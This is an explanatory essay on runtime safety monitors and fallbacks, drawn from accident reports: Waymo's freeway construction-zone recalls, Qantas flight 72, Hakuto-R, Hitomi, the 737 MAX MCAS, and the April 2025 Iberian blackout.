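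Waymo gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is an error in the sensed state, while the second looks more like a wrong specification. If the software ranked another hazard as more important, even a perfect prediction that the lane was closed would not have kept the car out. Waymo joins the two causes with "and/or", so it is unclear from its report how many of the incidents better sensing alone would have prevented.

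The fallback played little part in these incidents. Waymo writes that its cars could enter construction zones and "drive at speed", which suggests that the software detected no reason to slow down. The company again stopped using the freeways, and in June it released an update that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also expanded the help that remote workers could give to a car in a closed lane.

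Slowing down is sensible because an abrupt stop on a freeway is dangerous. Cruise had recalled its software over unexpected braking, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that such braking can lead to rear-end collisions. A car that stops inside the closed lane avoids some of that risk, but it may get in the way of workers and their vehicles, and it still needs a safe way out.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars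 from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurrent incursions" into construction zones that earlier corrections had not stopped.

Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it suspended driverless freeway rides in every city and issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the freeway recall listed 11 cases of cars entering closed lanes and that Waymo had not finished a remedy.

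The June update was meant to cover construction zones in general, but the November incidents show that it did not cover all of them. The update may still have made the cars enter closed zones less often. Checking this would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update.

The most dependable fallback in this case was to take every car off the freeways. This works whether the cause is poor sensing, a wrong priority or something nobody has identified, because it does not require any car to recognise a closure. However, it depends on the cars still being able to drive on city streets, and someone has to notice the problem first.

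### Whether the fixes cover more than one scenario

The best argument for these companies is that they can use one car's accident to improve all the others. Waymo began installing its construction-zone update on 16 June and had it on every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Human drivers do not learn from each other's mistakes nearly that fast. If the same errors account for many accidents, a series of such updates could make a fleet much safer. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

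The strength of this argument depends on how widely each fix applies, and many of the recalls concern a particular situation. Cruise updated its software after one of its cars mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* concludes that "this scenario would not recur". Cruise installed that update in March 2023, but it was irrelevant to the October accident in which a pedestrian was under a car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping, and a fix for that is unlikely to help with construction zones.

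In several of the recalls, the car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's recall over police hand signals and Cruise's accident fit the same pattern. Each company corrected the error in the situation where it had appeared, but the same weakness may exist wherever a car has to decide whether a stop is over.

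A broader fix would require independent evidence, from a person or a sensor that the driving software does not use, before a car moves off after any unusual stop. This would protect against some dangers that nobody has listed, but it would also make cars wait more often, and too many cars waiting at once can cause problems, as happened during the San Francisco outage. A designer can reduce the waiting by requiring confirmation only where driving on could do the most harm, such as after contact with a person. The designer then has to predict which stops those are, and the software has to recognise them.

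## Accident reports: aircraft and spacecraft

A driverless taxi can usually stop when its software's output is uncertain, but an aircraft or a descending spacecraft cannot. Its computers must keep controlling it with whatever measurements they have, so designers add runtime monitors for data, called filters here, that discard implausible sensor readings. On Qantas flight 72, a filter let false readings through, and a protective function acted on them. On the Hakuto-R lander and the Hitomi satellite, the filters discarded true readings.

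### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when its nose dropped abruptly. The movement threw most of the people without seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. In its report *In-flight upset* (2011), Australia's transport accident agency, the ATSB, ruled out turbulence and the pilots' inputs as causes. The flight control computers had pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was far from stalling.

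A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too high. If this angle gets too high, the A330's computers lower the nose, whatever the pilots are doing. The computers receive the angle from three separate units, each with its own sensor.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values, which ignores a single wrong value however large it is. The angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. During a test flight in December 1991, two wrong sensors did outvote a correct one, and Airbus redesigned the filter. The new version had four rules:

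1. The computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average can change.
2. If any sensor differs too much from the median of all three for more than a second, the computers ignore its unit for the rest of the flight.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 differs too much even for a moment, the computers keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. After 1.2 seconds, they accept the current average once, without comparing the sensors or limiting the change.

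Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time the computers could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre. A single short spike would be over by then, and an error that lasted the whole time would already have disqualified the unit under rule 2. But the rules did not protect against a second short spike present when the 1.2 seconds ended.

On flight 72, one unit began attaching the values of some measurements to the labels of others, without marking the data as invalid. Two minutes later, two of the resulting spikes had the critical timing. In Airbus's simulated reconstruction of the event, sensor 1 showed 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 the true angle of 2.3 degrees, so the computers accepted an average of about 26 degrees. Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees in total. The captain pulled back immediately, but his input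 had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it returned to its altitude.

The protection would have been appropriate if the angle had really been 26 degrees. The error was in the sensed state, and duplicating the computers did not prevent it. Each computer has two channels that check each other, and separate teams wrote the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, so its flaw was a common-cause failure, and both channels accepted the second spike. The channels briefly disagreed only because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. That disagreement made the first computer hand over control to others that used the same filter, and less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again.

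Airbus had considered a false pitch-down when it designed the system. Its safety assessment found only one possible cause, two units supplying wrong data at the same time, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The company knew spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. The maker of the units had not listed repeated spikes as a failure mode. The unmodelled failure mode was therefore a pattern of sensor errors, and the model of how the aircraft flies was sound.

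The designers had also limited what the protection could do near the ground, though nobody had thought of the spikes. Below 500 feet, one of the two functions waited two seconds before acting, and the other worked only at high speed. Partly because of these limits, the ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

Airbus first gave pilots a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same fault appeared on another A330 in December 2008, the crew used the procedure to switch off the unit's air data after 28 seconds. Airbus then replaced the filter with one that has no 1.2-second hold and rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping. According to the ATSB (2011), incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects the algorithm. Airbus also tested how the computers handled other measurements and other patterns of error, and changed several of the algorithms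 for those measurements. This correction was broader than many of the driverless car recalls, which each dealt with a particular traffic situation.

The old filter had also prevented many problems. It removed almost all of the many spikes on flight 72, and the unit that produced them had also produced spikes for half an hour in 2006 without affecting the flight path.

### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than one metre per second, but was still about five kilometres above the surface. ispace (2023) traced the error to the software that checked the altitude readings.

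The lander estimated its altitude from its own measured motion and corrected the estimate with a laser rangefinder's measurement of the distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the estimate and the rangefinder's reading agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground dropped by about three kilometres and the reading rose by the same amount. The software had not been designed for such a large difference. It treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on.

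The software eventually estimated an altitude of zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up and descending slowly. At one metre per second, the lander would have needed about 83 minutes to reach the ground, and it ran out of fuel first. A five-kilometre fall in the Moon's gravity takes about 79 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second, which fits the impact speed of more than 100 metres per second that SpaceNews gives. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* adds that amateur radio observers who followed the lander's signals independently concluded that it had fallen freely. ispace does not explain why the final error was five kilometres when the cliff was only about three kilometres high.

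Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said the filter's purpose was "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". If the filter had accepted a reading three kilometres too high, the lander might have braked too late.

The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. On the approach there, a sudden jump of three kilometres would probably have meant a failed sensor. After the main design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater to get more value from the mission for itself and its customers. The company says the change affected its testing plans and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The filter's assumption about terrain may have been reasonable for the plain, but it was false at the crater rim. The terrain belonged in the plant model, so changing the landing site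 required rechecking the filter even if the lander stayed the same.

For its second mission, ispace modified the software to help the lander cope with more kinds of terrain. It also "carefully selected" the approach to the landing site, as Ujiie says in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, which kept the lander away from terrain it might not handle.

The second lander also crashed, in June 2025, because valid rangefinder readings arrived too late for it to slow down. ispace (2025) concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start, and ruled out the guidance software as the cause. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials considered the software fixes successful. However, the route was chosen partly to suit the software, so the flight did not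 test it severely. The second crash also shows that the designers of the first filter had good reason to worry about the rangefinder, although a filter that rejects wrong readings does not help when valid readings are missing.

### Hitomi

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray observatory that cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. It broke apart in orbit on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, investigated the loss of its own satellite in the *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016). Hitomi was out of contact with the ground at the decisive moments, so JAXA reconstructed parts of the sequence from earlier and later data and from simulations.

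The satellite used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning, and its software added up these measurements to estimate where it was pointing. Small gyroscope errors build up over time, so the software also estimated the gyroscopes' error. It corrected both estimates with a star tracker, a camera that works out its direction from the positions of stars.

Each time Hitomi turned to a new target, the software restarted the error estimate. To save observing time, the designers had made the estimate react strongly to the first star readings, so it briefly became much too large. Normally, further readings soon corrected it. On 26 March, the star tracker lost its stars just after the restart, and the estimated error stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. Hitomi was holding still, but the software calculated that it was turning at that rate.

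The tracker recovered about four minutes later. By then, an error of 21.7 degrees per hour in the estimated rotation rate had produced an error of about 1.4 degrees in the estimated orientation. The software was designed to ignore the tracker whenever its readings differed from this estimate by more than one degree, because the readings sometimes contained noise and the gyroscopes were usually accurate. It therefore rejected the readings that could have corrected the error. To stop a rotation that was not happening, the software used the satellite's reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft by changing their own speed, and this set the satellite rotating in the opposite direction.

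This rotation was so slow that a full turn would have taken more than 16 hours. It turned the solar panels away from the Sun, and a separate check on the Sun's direction should have detected this. Hitomi had a Sun sensor, but its reliable field of view was 20 degrees, and the satellite needed to point up to 30 degrees away from the Sun's direction in normal use. The designers worried that using the sensor would interrupt observations unnecessarily, so the check instead calculated the Sun's direction from the same estimate that was wrong, and it found nothing unusual.

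JAXA had also considered an automatic alarm for a long period without star tracker updates, but left the monitoring to ground staff, who did not receive clear enough instructions. When Hitomi next made contact, its data already showed low power and unusual temperatures.

Hitomi's wheels kept storing momentum. The satellite normally removed the excess with magnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but this did not work properly because its estimate of where it was pointing was wrong. When the stored momentum reached its limit, the software switched to a fallback that uses thrusters to stop the rotation and turn the panels towards the Sun. According to JAXA's simulations, the thrusters made the satellite spin faster instead.

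The cause was a table of thruster settings that staff had sent to Hitomi four weeks earlier. The satellite had just extended a long structure carrying some of its instruments. This changed its balance, so it needed new settings. A contractor's employee, doing this work for the first time and without a manual, did not know that some negative numbers had to be entered as positive ones. Nobody tested the new settings in the simulator, and JAXA did not check them before ordering their use.

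The table was a small plant model that described how each thruster would turn the satellite. With the wrong signs, a command to slow the rotation could speed it up. JAXA calculated that the extended structure could break at a rotation rate of 90 degrees per second, about 15,000 times the rate that had triggered the fallback.

JAXA drew three technical lessons for other satellites. Software should not keep ignoring a star tracker for a long time. When star data are unavailable, the fault check should use actual measurements, such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the panels. Staff should normally use only thruster settings that they verified before launch, and should test any others in a simulator first.

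### The 737 MAX and the October 2025 A320 event

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback if MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim system, failed. It assumed they would recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counter it within seconds. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not simulated the other alarms that a false angle-of-attack reading would set off at the same time. Boeing's model of pilot behaviour therefore left out the confusion those alarms could cause.

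People disagree about whether MCAS counts as a monitor. Boeing described it as a handling aid, added to make the controls respond at high angles of attack as regulators require, which would make it part of the ordinary control system. Many others called it an anti-stall system, and it did compare a measurement with a limit and then act without a command from the pilots. Under either description, the crashes are strong evidence of the danger of an automatic response that relies on one sensor, but weaker evidence about monitors built to override an unsafe controller.

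The revised MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ too much. It can act only once each time the angle becomes high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people needed hospital treatment. Airbus announced in November 2025 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Its preliminary assessment was that a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons may have contributed to the event. About 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a correction. Most only had to go back to an earlier software version, but some needed different hardware.

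The Qantas correction could not have prevented this event, because the A320 had never used the filter with the 1.2-second hold. But the ATSB had warned in 2011 that high-energy particles could disturb aircraft electronics. It considered a particle strike as a possible trigger for the fault on flight 72 but lacked enough evidence to decide.

### Why no plausibility threshold suits every case

A plausibility check compares a sensor's reading with a prediction or with other sensors' readings, and rejects the reading if the difference is too large. A large difference shows that something is wrong, but not what it is.

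| Accident | What the software compared | What was wrong | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | One angle-of-attack sensor with the median of three | The reading | Rejected the first spike, then accepted the second |
| Hakuto-R | The rangefinder with the estimated altitude | The estimate | Rejected correct readings until the crash |
| Hitomi | The star tracker with the estimated direction | The estimate | Rejected correct readings until the satellite lost control |

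Stricter rejection would have helped Qantas 72, but it would not have saved Hakuto-R or Hitomi. Changing the threshold cannot solve this problem. Suppose a lander's rangefinder suddenly shows three kilometres more than predicted, either because the lander has crossed a cliff or because the instrument has failed. A two-kilometre threshold rejects the reading in both cases, and a four-kilometre threshold accepts it in both. If the lander rejects a true reading, it may brake far above the ground, and if it accepts a false one, it may hit the ground at high speed. This is an example of the limit that Wan and colleagues proved for situations a monitor cannot distinguish.

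Waiting for more readings can help. The false spikes on flight 72 each lasted less than a second, while Hakuto-R's rangefinder kept showing the greater distance. A filter that rejected a sudden change at first but accepted it after several seconds of consistent readings might have handled both. But sensors can be consistently wrong. In the first 737 MAX crash, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high throughout the flight.

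A time limit on rejection also creates a risk, because the software can accept a false value when the time runs out. JAXA's advice not to ignore a star tracker for long would probably have helped Hitomi, but the A330 had a similar rule. Its computers stopped using the old value after 1.2 seconds and then accepted a false one without checking it. A safer rule would require other evidence before the software uses a rejected sensor again.

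### What independent sensors would have changed

The dilemma is worst when the software has only one reading and one prediction. Another sensor can show which of them is wrong, and would probably have prevented several of these accidents. If Hakuto-R had carried a second working altimeter, both would have shown the jump at the crater rim, and the software could have treated it as a real change in ground height. The 737 MAX already had a second angle-of-attack sensor, and comparing the two would have revealed the false readings.

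One of Hitomi's two star trackers was off because staff had not finished adjusting the settings. JAXA's analysis indicates that a Sun sensor with a wider view could have triggered an earlier recovery with the reaction wheels, before the thrusters were needed. The wrong thruster settings would still have been on board in the next emergency.

Qantas 72 is a harder case for this argument because the aircraft had three sensors and two of them were correct. The simplest voting method, taking the median, would have reduced readings of 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 degrees to 2.3 and prevented the pitch-down. But the median is wrong when two sensors on the same side of the aircraft share an error, as happened in 1991. Extra sensors help most when they do not share a location, a design or software. Estimating how often supposedly independent parts fail together requires reliability statistics.

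Even when software can reliably detect that two sensors disagree, it still needs a safe response. On a 737 MAX, the software can switch MCAS off without determining which sensor is right, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A lander with two conflicting altitude readings must still time its braking, so it needs either a third source of information or a way to climb and try again, both of which add weight.

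Designers can also limit the damage that a protective function does when its information is wrong. The A330's limits near the ground did this, and so does the rule that MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. For Hitomi, a useful limit would have been to stop firing the thrusters if the measured spin kept increasing. Designers could have set this limit without foreseeing a sign error in the settings, but it would have required working gyroscopes and a satellite that could survive for a while without thrusters.

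## Accident report: the Iberian blackout of April 2025

The aircraft and spacecraft accidents each involved a few monitors on one machine. A power grid has many thousands of monitors with different owners, and most of them protect only the equipment beside them. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, these monitors disconnected one generator after another in Spain, and within half a minute all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. An automatic emergency scheme worked as designed but could not stop the collapse and may have made it worse.

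ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, asked a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the conclusions the panel published in March 2026.

### Voltage, frequency and reactive power

Grid operators have to keep frequency and voltage close to their targets. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which should be 50 in Europe. It is almost the same everywhere in a connected grid, and it falls when consumers draw more power than generators supply. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from place to place. On Spain's main transmission lines it should be about 400 kilovolts (kV).

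Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars (Mvar) and the power that consumers use in megawatts (MW). A local surplus of reactive power raises the local voltage. Generators and shunt reactors can absorb the surplus. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

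A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. Its net production is roughly

*Q* = *BV*² − *XI*²

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are constants for the line. The amount it produces hardly depends on how much power the line carries, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. For example, a busy line might produce 60 Mvar and absorb 90, which leaves a net absorption of 30. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 22.5 Mvar and adds 37.5 to the grid. Lines that carry less power therefore push the voltage up.

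### Relays and load shedding as monitors

A protection relay measures a quantity such as voltage and opens a switch when the measurement passes a threshold, sometimes after a delay. Load shedding disconnects consumers in steps as the frequency falls. Both are runtime monitors with a fixed fallback, although neither supervises a learned controller.

An overvoltage relay relies on a very small model in which high voltage damages equipment and disconnected equipment is safe. This is usually true for the transformer or solar farm it protects, but the model doesn't include how disconnecting that equipment affects the rest of the grid.

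Suppose ten solar farms in one area have relays that trip at 440 kV, and each farm that disconnects raises the local voltage by 3 kV. At 438 kV, every farm is within its limit. If one relay trips by mistake, the voltage rises to 441 kV and the other nine relays correctly trip too. The area then loses all its generation, even though each relay has protected its own farm. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem when each stopped and waited cautiously, and together they blocked the streets.

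Load shedding is meant to protect the whole grid. It relies on a model in which low frequency means too little generation to meet demand, so removing demand will restore the balance.

### From the oscillations to the collapse

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. The first swings began at 12:03, at 0.63 cycles per second, and the second at 12:19, at 0.2 cycles per second, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the panel's report. The second is a well-known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid swing against each other.

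Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, responded with measures agreed with its French counterpart. It cut exports, reconnected transmission lines, and switched a direct-current link to France to a constant flow. These measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage. With lower exports, the lines from the south carried less power and absorbed less reactive power. According to the Spanish government's investigating committee, operators had left some of the reconnected lines out of service to avoid high voltages.

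The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down, to 375 kV in places, so the operators disconnected shunt reactors. When the voltage recovered, they began to reconnect the reactors by hand, but at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use. Red Eléctrica had also asked a gas-fired power station in the south to start up and help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half to start.

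By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage was below 420 kV. Over the next minute, large wind and solar farms reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less and the voltage rose faster. The disconnections then began.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada disconnects, which removes 355 MW of generation. |
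| 12:33:16 | Solar generators in Badajoz disconnect, removing another 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar farms in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Load shedding follows. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The lines to Morocco have already done so. |
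| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses. |

The first three losses totaled 2,010 MW over about 20 seconds. Rouco (2026) points out in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* that Spanish rules require the grid to survive a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. The lost generation alone should therefore not have caused a blackout.

When generators disconnected, the grid lost equipment that had been holding the voltage down. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) reports that the generators behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at the nearby substation rose from about 418 to 424 kV. Less power then flowed north, so the lines absorbed less reactive power too. Each further disconnection raised the voltage in both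 ways, which tripped more relays.

One set of relays did protect the wider system by disconnecting the alternating-current lines to France when the two sides lost synchronism. Apart from a small area near the border, the rest of Europe experienced no disturbance. But the direct-current link, which operators had set to a constant flow to damp the oscillations, kept exporting 1,000 MW to France while Spain was running out of power.

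### A gap of five kilovolts

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, above the usual European limit of 420 kV. Its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which generators could disconnect. The loss of the Granada transformer alone raised the voltage nearby by about 6 kV.

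Red Eléctrica stresses that these figures are minimum requirements and that generator owners could have set their relays higher. Newer generators must withstand 440 kV for an hour, and up to 480 kV for a short time. But the panel found that many settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays tripped below the required voltage, and others tripped instantly instead of allowing time for a brief spike to pass.

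The Granada relay shows how hard it can be to tell a bad setting from a misleading measurement. It was on the 220 kV side of the transformer and tripped at about 242.5 kV, apparently without a delay. The owner told the government's committee that the setting was correct and the relay had worked properly. However, Red Eléctrica measured only about 424 kV on the other side of the transformer, which would normally correspond to about 233 kV on the relay's side.

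According to Red Eléctrica's explanation, the transformer's adjustable ratio was still set for the low voltages during the oscillations. If so, the relay correctly measured a high local voltage even though the voltage on the main grid was acceptable. But the committee also obtained recordings from the same installation in which no voltage exceeded 1.08 times normal, or about 238 kV, which is compatible with the relay having tripped too early.

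There is less evidence about the later disconnections. At one Badajoz substation, the committee's last reading from the generator's control centre came six seconds before the first disconnection. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel did not know the cause of most of the trips in the third group after its first phase of work. For the largest of these, in Seville, Red Eléctrica gives a voltage of 437.9 kV just before the trip, above the operating limit but below the 440 kV that newer generators must withstand.

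### How removing demand can raise the voltage

Load shedding began when the frequency fell to 49.5 cycles per second, first disconnecting about 2,000 MW of pumps that move water uphill to store energy. It disconnected another 588 MW of pumps at 49.3 and began disconnecting industrial consumers and local networks at 49.

This was the right response to the falling frequency, because removing demand brings it closer to the available generation. But it also reduces the current in the lines. In the equation above, *XI*² shrinks while *BV*² does not, so the lines add more reactive power to the grid and the voltage rises. If that rise trips more generators, the frequency falls again and the scheme disconnects more consumers.

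Load shedding helps overall only if it disconnects more load than generation. Removing 2,000 MW of pumps narrows the shortfall by 2,000 MW, but if the resulting rise in voltage disconnects more than 2,000 MW of generation, the shortfall grows.

In a more familiar kind of collapse, voltage falls as demand rises. Spain came close to one in December 2001, when there was too little reactive power near consumers. Shedding load in that situation moves both frequency and voltage in the right direction, so the scheme's simple model works even though it omits voltage.

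Rooftop solar panels weaken the scheme further, because disconnecting a district also disconnects its panels. If a district uses 10 MW and its panels produce 4 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 6 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it removes 2 MW of supply from the grid. According to Power Magazine, the expert panel recommended blocking the disconnection of districts that are sending power to the grid.

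The three main investigations differ on whether load shedding made this collapse worse:

- The Spanish government's committee considers it probable. It found that load shedding worked as designed but may have raised the voltage by unloading the lines further. Even after the last step, at 12:33:23, some voltages were still more than 20% above normal, so generators would have kept disconnecting.
- Red Eléctrica is more definite. It writes that load shedding raised the voltage and spread the problem from the south to the northern half of the country.
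- The expert panel's summary is more cautious. ENTSO-E states that the emergency schemes were "unable to stop the blackout due to its overvoltage nature", but does not list load shedding among the causes.

The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry, concludes in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that load shedding tends to worsen overvoltage and speed up collapse on grids with too little voltage control. The committee and Red Eléctrica disagree about who was to blame, but they also agree on the direction of the effect. The general effect is well established, but how much it mattered on 28 April is much less certain.

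Load shedding cannot have started the cascade, because about 2,000 MW of generation had disconnected before the frequency fell far enough to trigger it. Leaving the consumers connected would probably not have saved the grid, since the frequency would have kept falling. Load shedding most likely worsened somewhat a collapse that was already under way.

More protection against low frequency would not have helped. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the grid would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows any change in frequency, and some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of it. Like the margin of a safety filter, extra inertia helps only against the kind of disturbance it is meant for.

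### What the defence plan left out and what engineers already knew

A grid's defence plan is its set of automatic emergency measures, including load shedding. The Spanish and Portuguese plans were designed mainly for a shortage of generation. According to Power Magazine, the panel found them "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse". ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

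The rules for classifying incidents were also written for slower events. They count high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. An extract from the panel's report, republished as *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), explains that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that helped to cause the blackout did not count as a violation.

Rouco reproduced the physical mechanism of the blackout with a simulation of the grid as it was at 12:30. At one substation in the south, the simulated grid could lose only 1,268 MW of generation before the voltage went out of control. Without the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour, it could have lost 2,964 MW. With the generators that were running two days later, including five gas-fired units in Andalusia, it could have lost 2,758 MW. The study was commissioned by Endesa and Iberdrola, two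 large power companies with an interest in blaming Red Eléctrica, so its exact figures deserve some caution. But it shows that engineers could calculate the danger with existing methods.

There had also been warning signs. Companies told the government's committee that voltages had been unstable on four days earlier in 2025, two of them in the week before the blackout. Shortly after 11:00 on the morning of the blackout, railway transformers at two substations disconnected while voltage was rising. Red Eléctrica later described this as a possible prelude to what happened elsewhere.

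The main weaknesses can be sorted by whether the defence plan lacked them or engineers already knew of them.

| Weakness | Status before the blackout |
|---|---|
| Load shedding during a fast rise in voltage | Outside the defence plan's model |
| Rooftop solar panels that disconnect at high voltage | Mostly invisible to grid operators |
| An operating limit of 435 kV | Known, but it left almost no margin |
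| Relays that trip too early or without a delay | Rules existed, but many settings diverged from them |
| Shunt reactors | Available, but operators had to switch them by hand |
| Reactive power from large power stations | Required, but several stations did not deliver enough |
| Wind and solar farms that do not respond to voltage | Known, and the rules allowed it |

Most of these weaknesses were known, so the blackout was only partly the result of an unmodelled failure mode. The gap was in the defence plan, the last line of defence, which had no response to a fast rise in voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade despite this gap.

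Operators may also know that relays exist without having their real settings in a model. They cannot simulate a cascade accurately if they assume that all generators meet the legal minimum for staying connected when some disconnect earlier. North American grid operators have had a related problem with their models of inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

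### Who was responsible

All the main parties agree that the grid could not absorb enough reactive power. They disagree about whether Red Eléctrica planned for too little absorption or the power companies failed to deliver what it had planned.

In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica blames generators that disconnected when they should not have and large power stations that did not control the voltage as the rules required. It says it made its usual calculations for the day, "always assuming that all groups comply" with their obligations. It also argues that grids have to withstand the loss of any one component, and in some cases two, but that at least twelve such failures occurred on 28 April.

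The number of failures overstates how unlucky the grid was, because they were not independent. Each disconnection raised the voltage, which made the next one more likely. If power stations had failed to deliver enough reactive power on earlier occasions, the assumption that they would all comply was a weak part of Red Eléctrica's own model.

The power companies blame Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association said that Red Eléctrica had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large spinning generators that can control voltage). She also said it had ignored repeated warnings. EPRI, whose review Endesa and Iberdrola paid for, adds that one of the scheduled generators became unavailable the night before and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. In recordings that Endesa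 supplied, the operators discuss a shortage of voltage control in the south.

The government's committee found fault on both sides, but Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the committee placed much of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica for choosing the wrong mix of generation. The minister in charge said earlier action on voltage could have avoided the point of no return, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025).

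The expert panel did not assign liability, and its findings partly support each side. Several large power stations met their target for reactive power less than 75% of the time, which favours Red Eléctrica's account. But the rules did not specify how quickly stations had to respond and imposed no financial penalty for falling short. The panel included one member from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator, although experts from Austria and Hungary led it (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*).

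The dispute is over whether the power stations scheduled for that day would have been enough if they had all followed the rules. If so, the main failure was noncompliance, and stricter enforcement might prevent another blackout. Otherwise, Red Eléctrica needed a larger margin even with perfect compliance. In either case, a plan that depends on dozens of companies all complying is not very robust.

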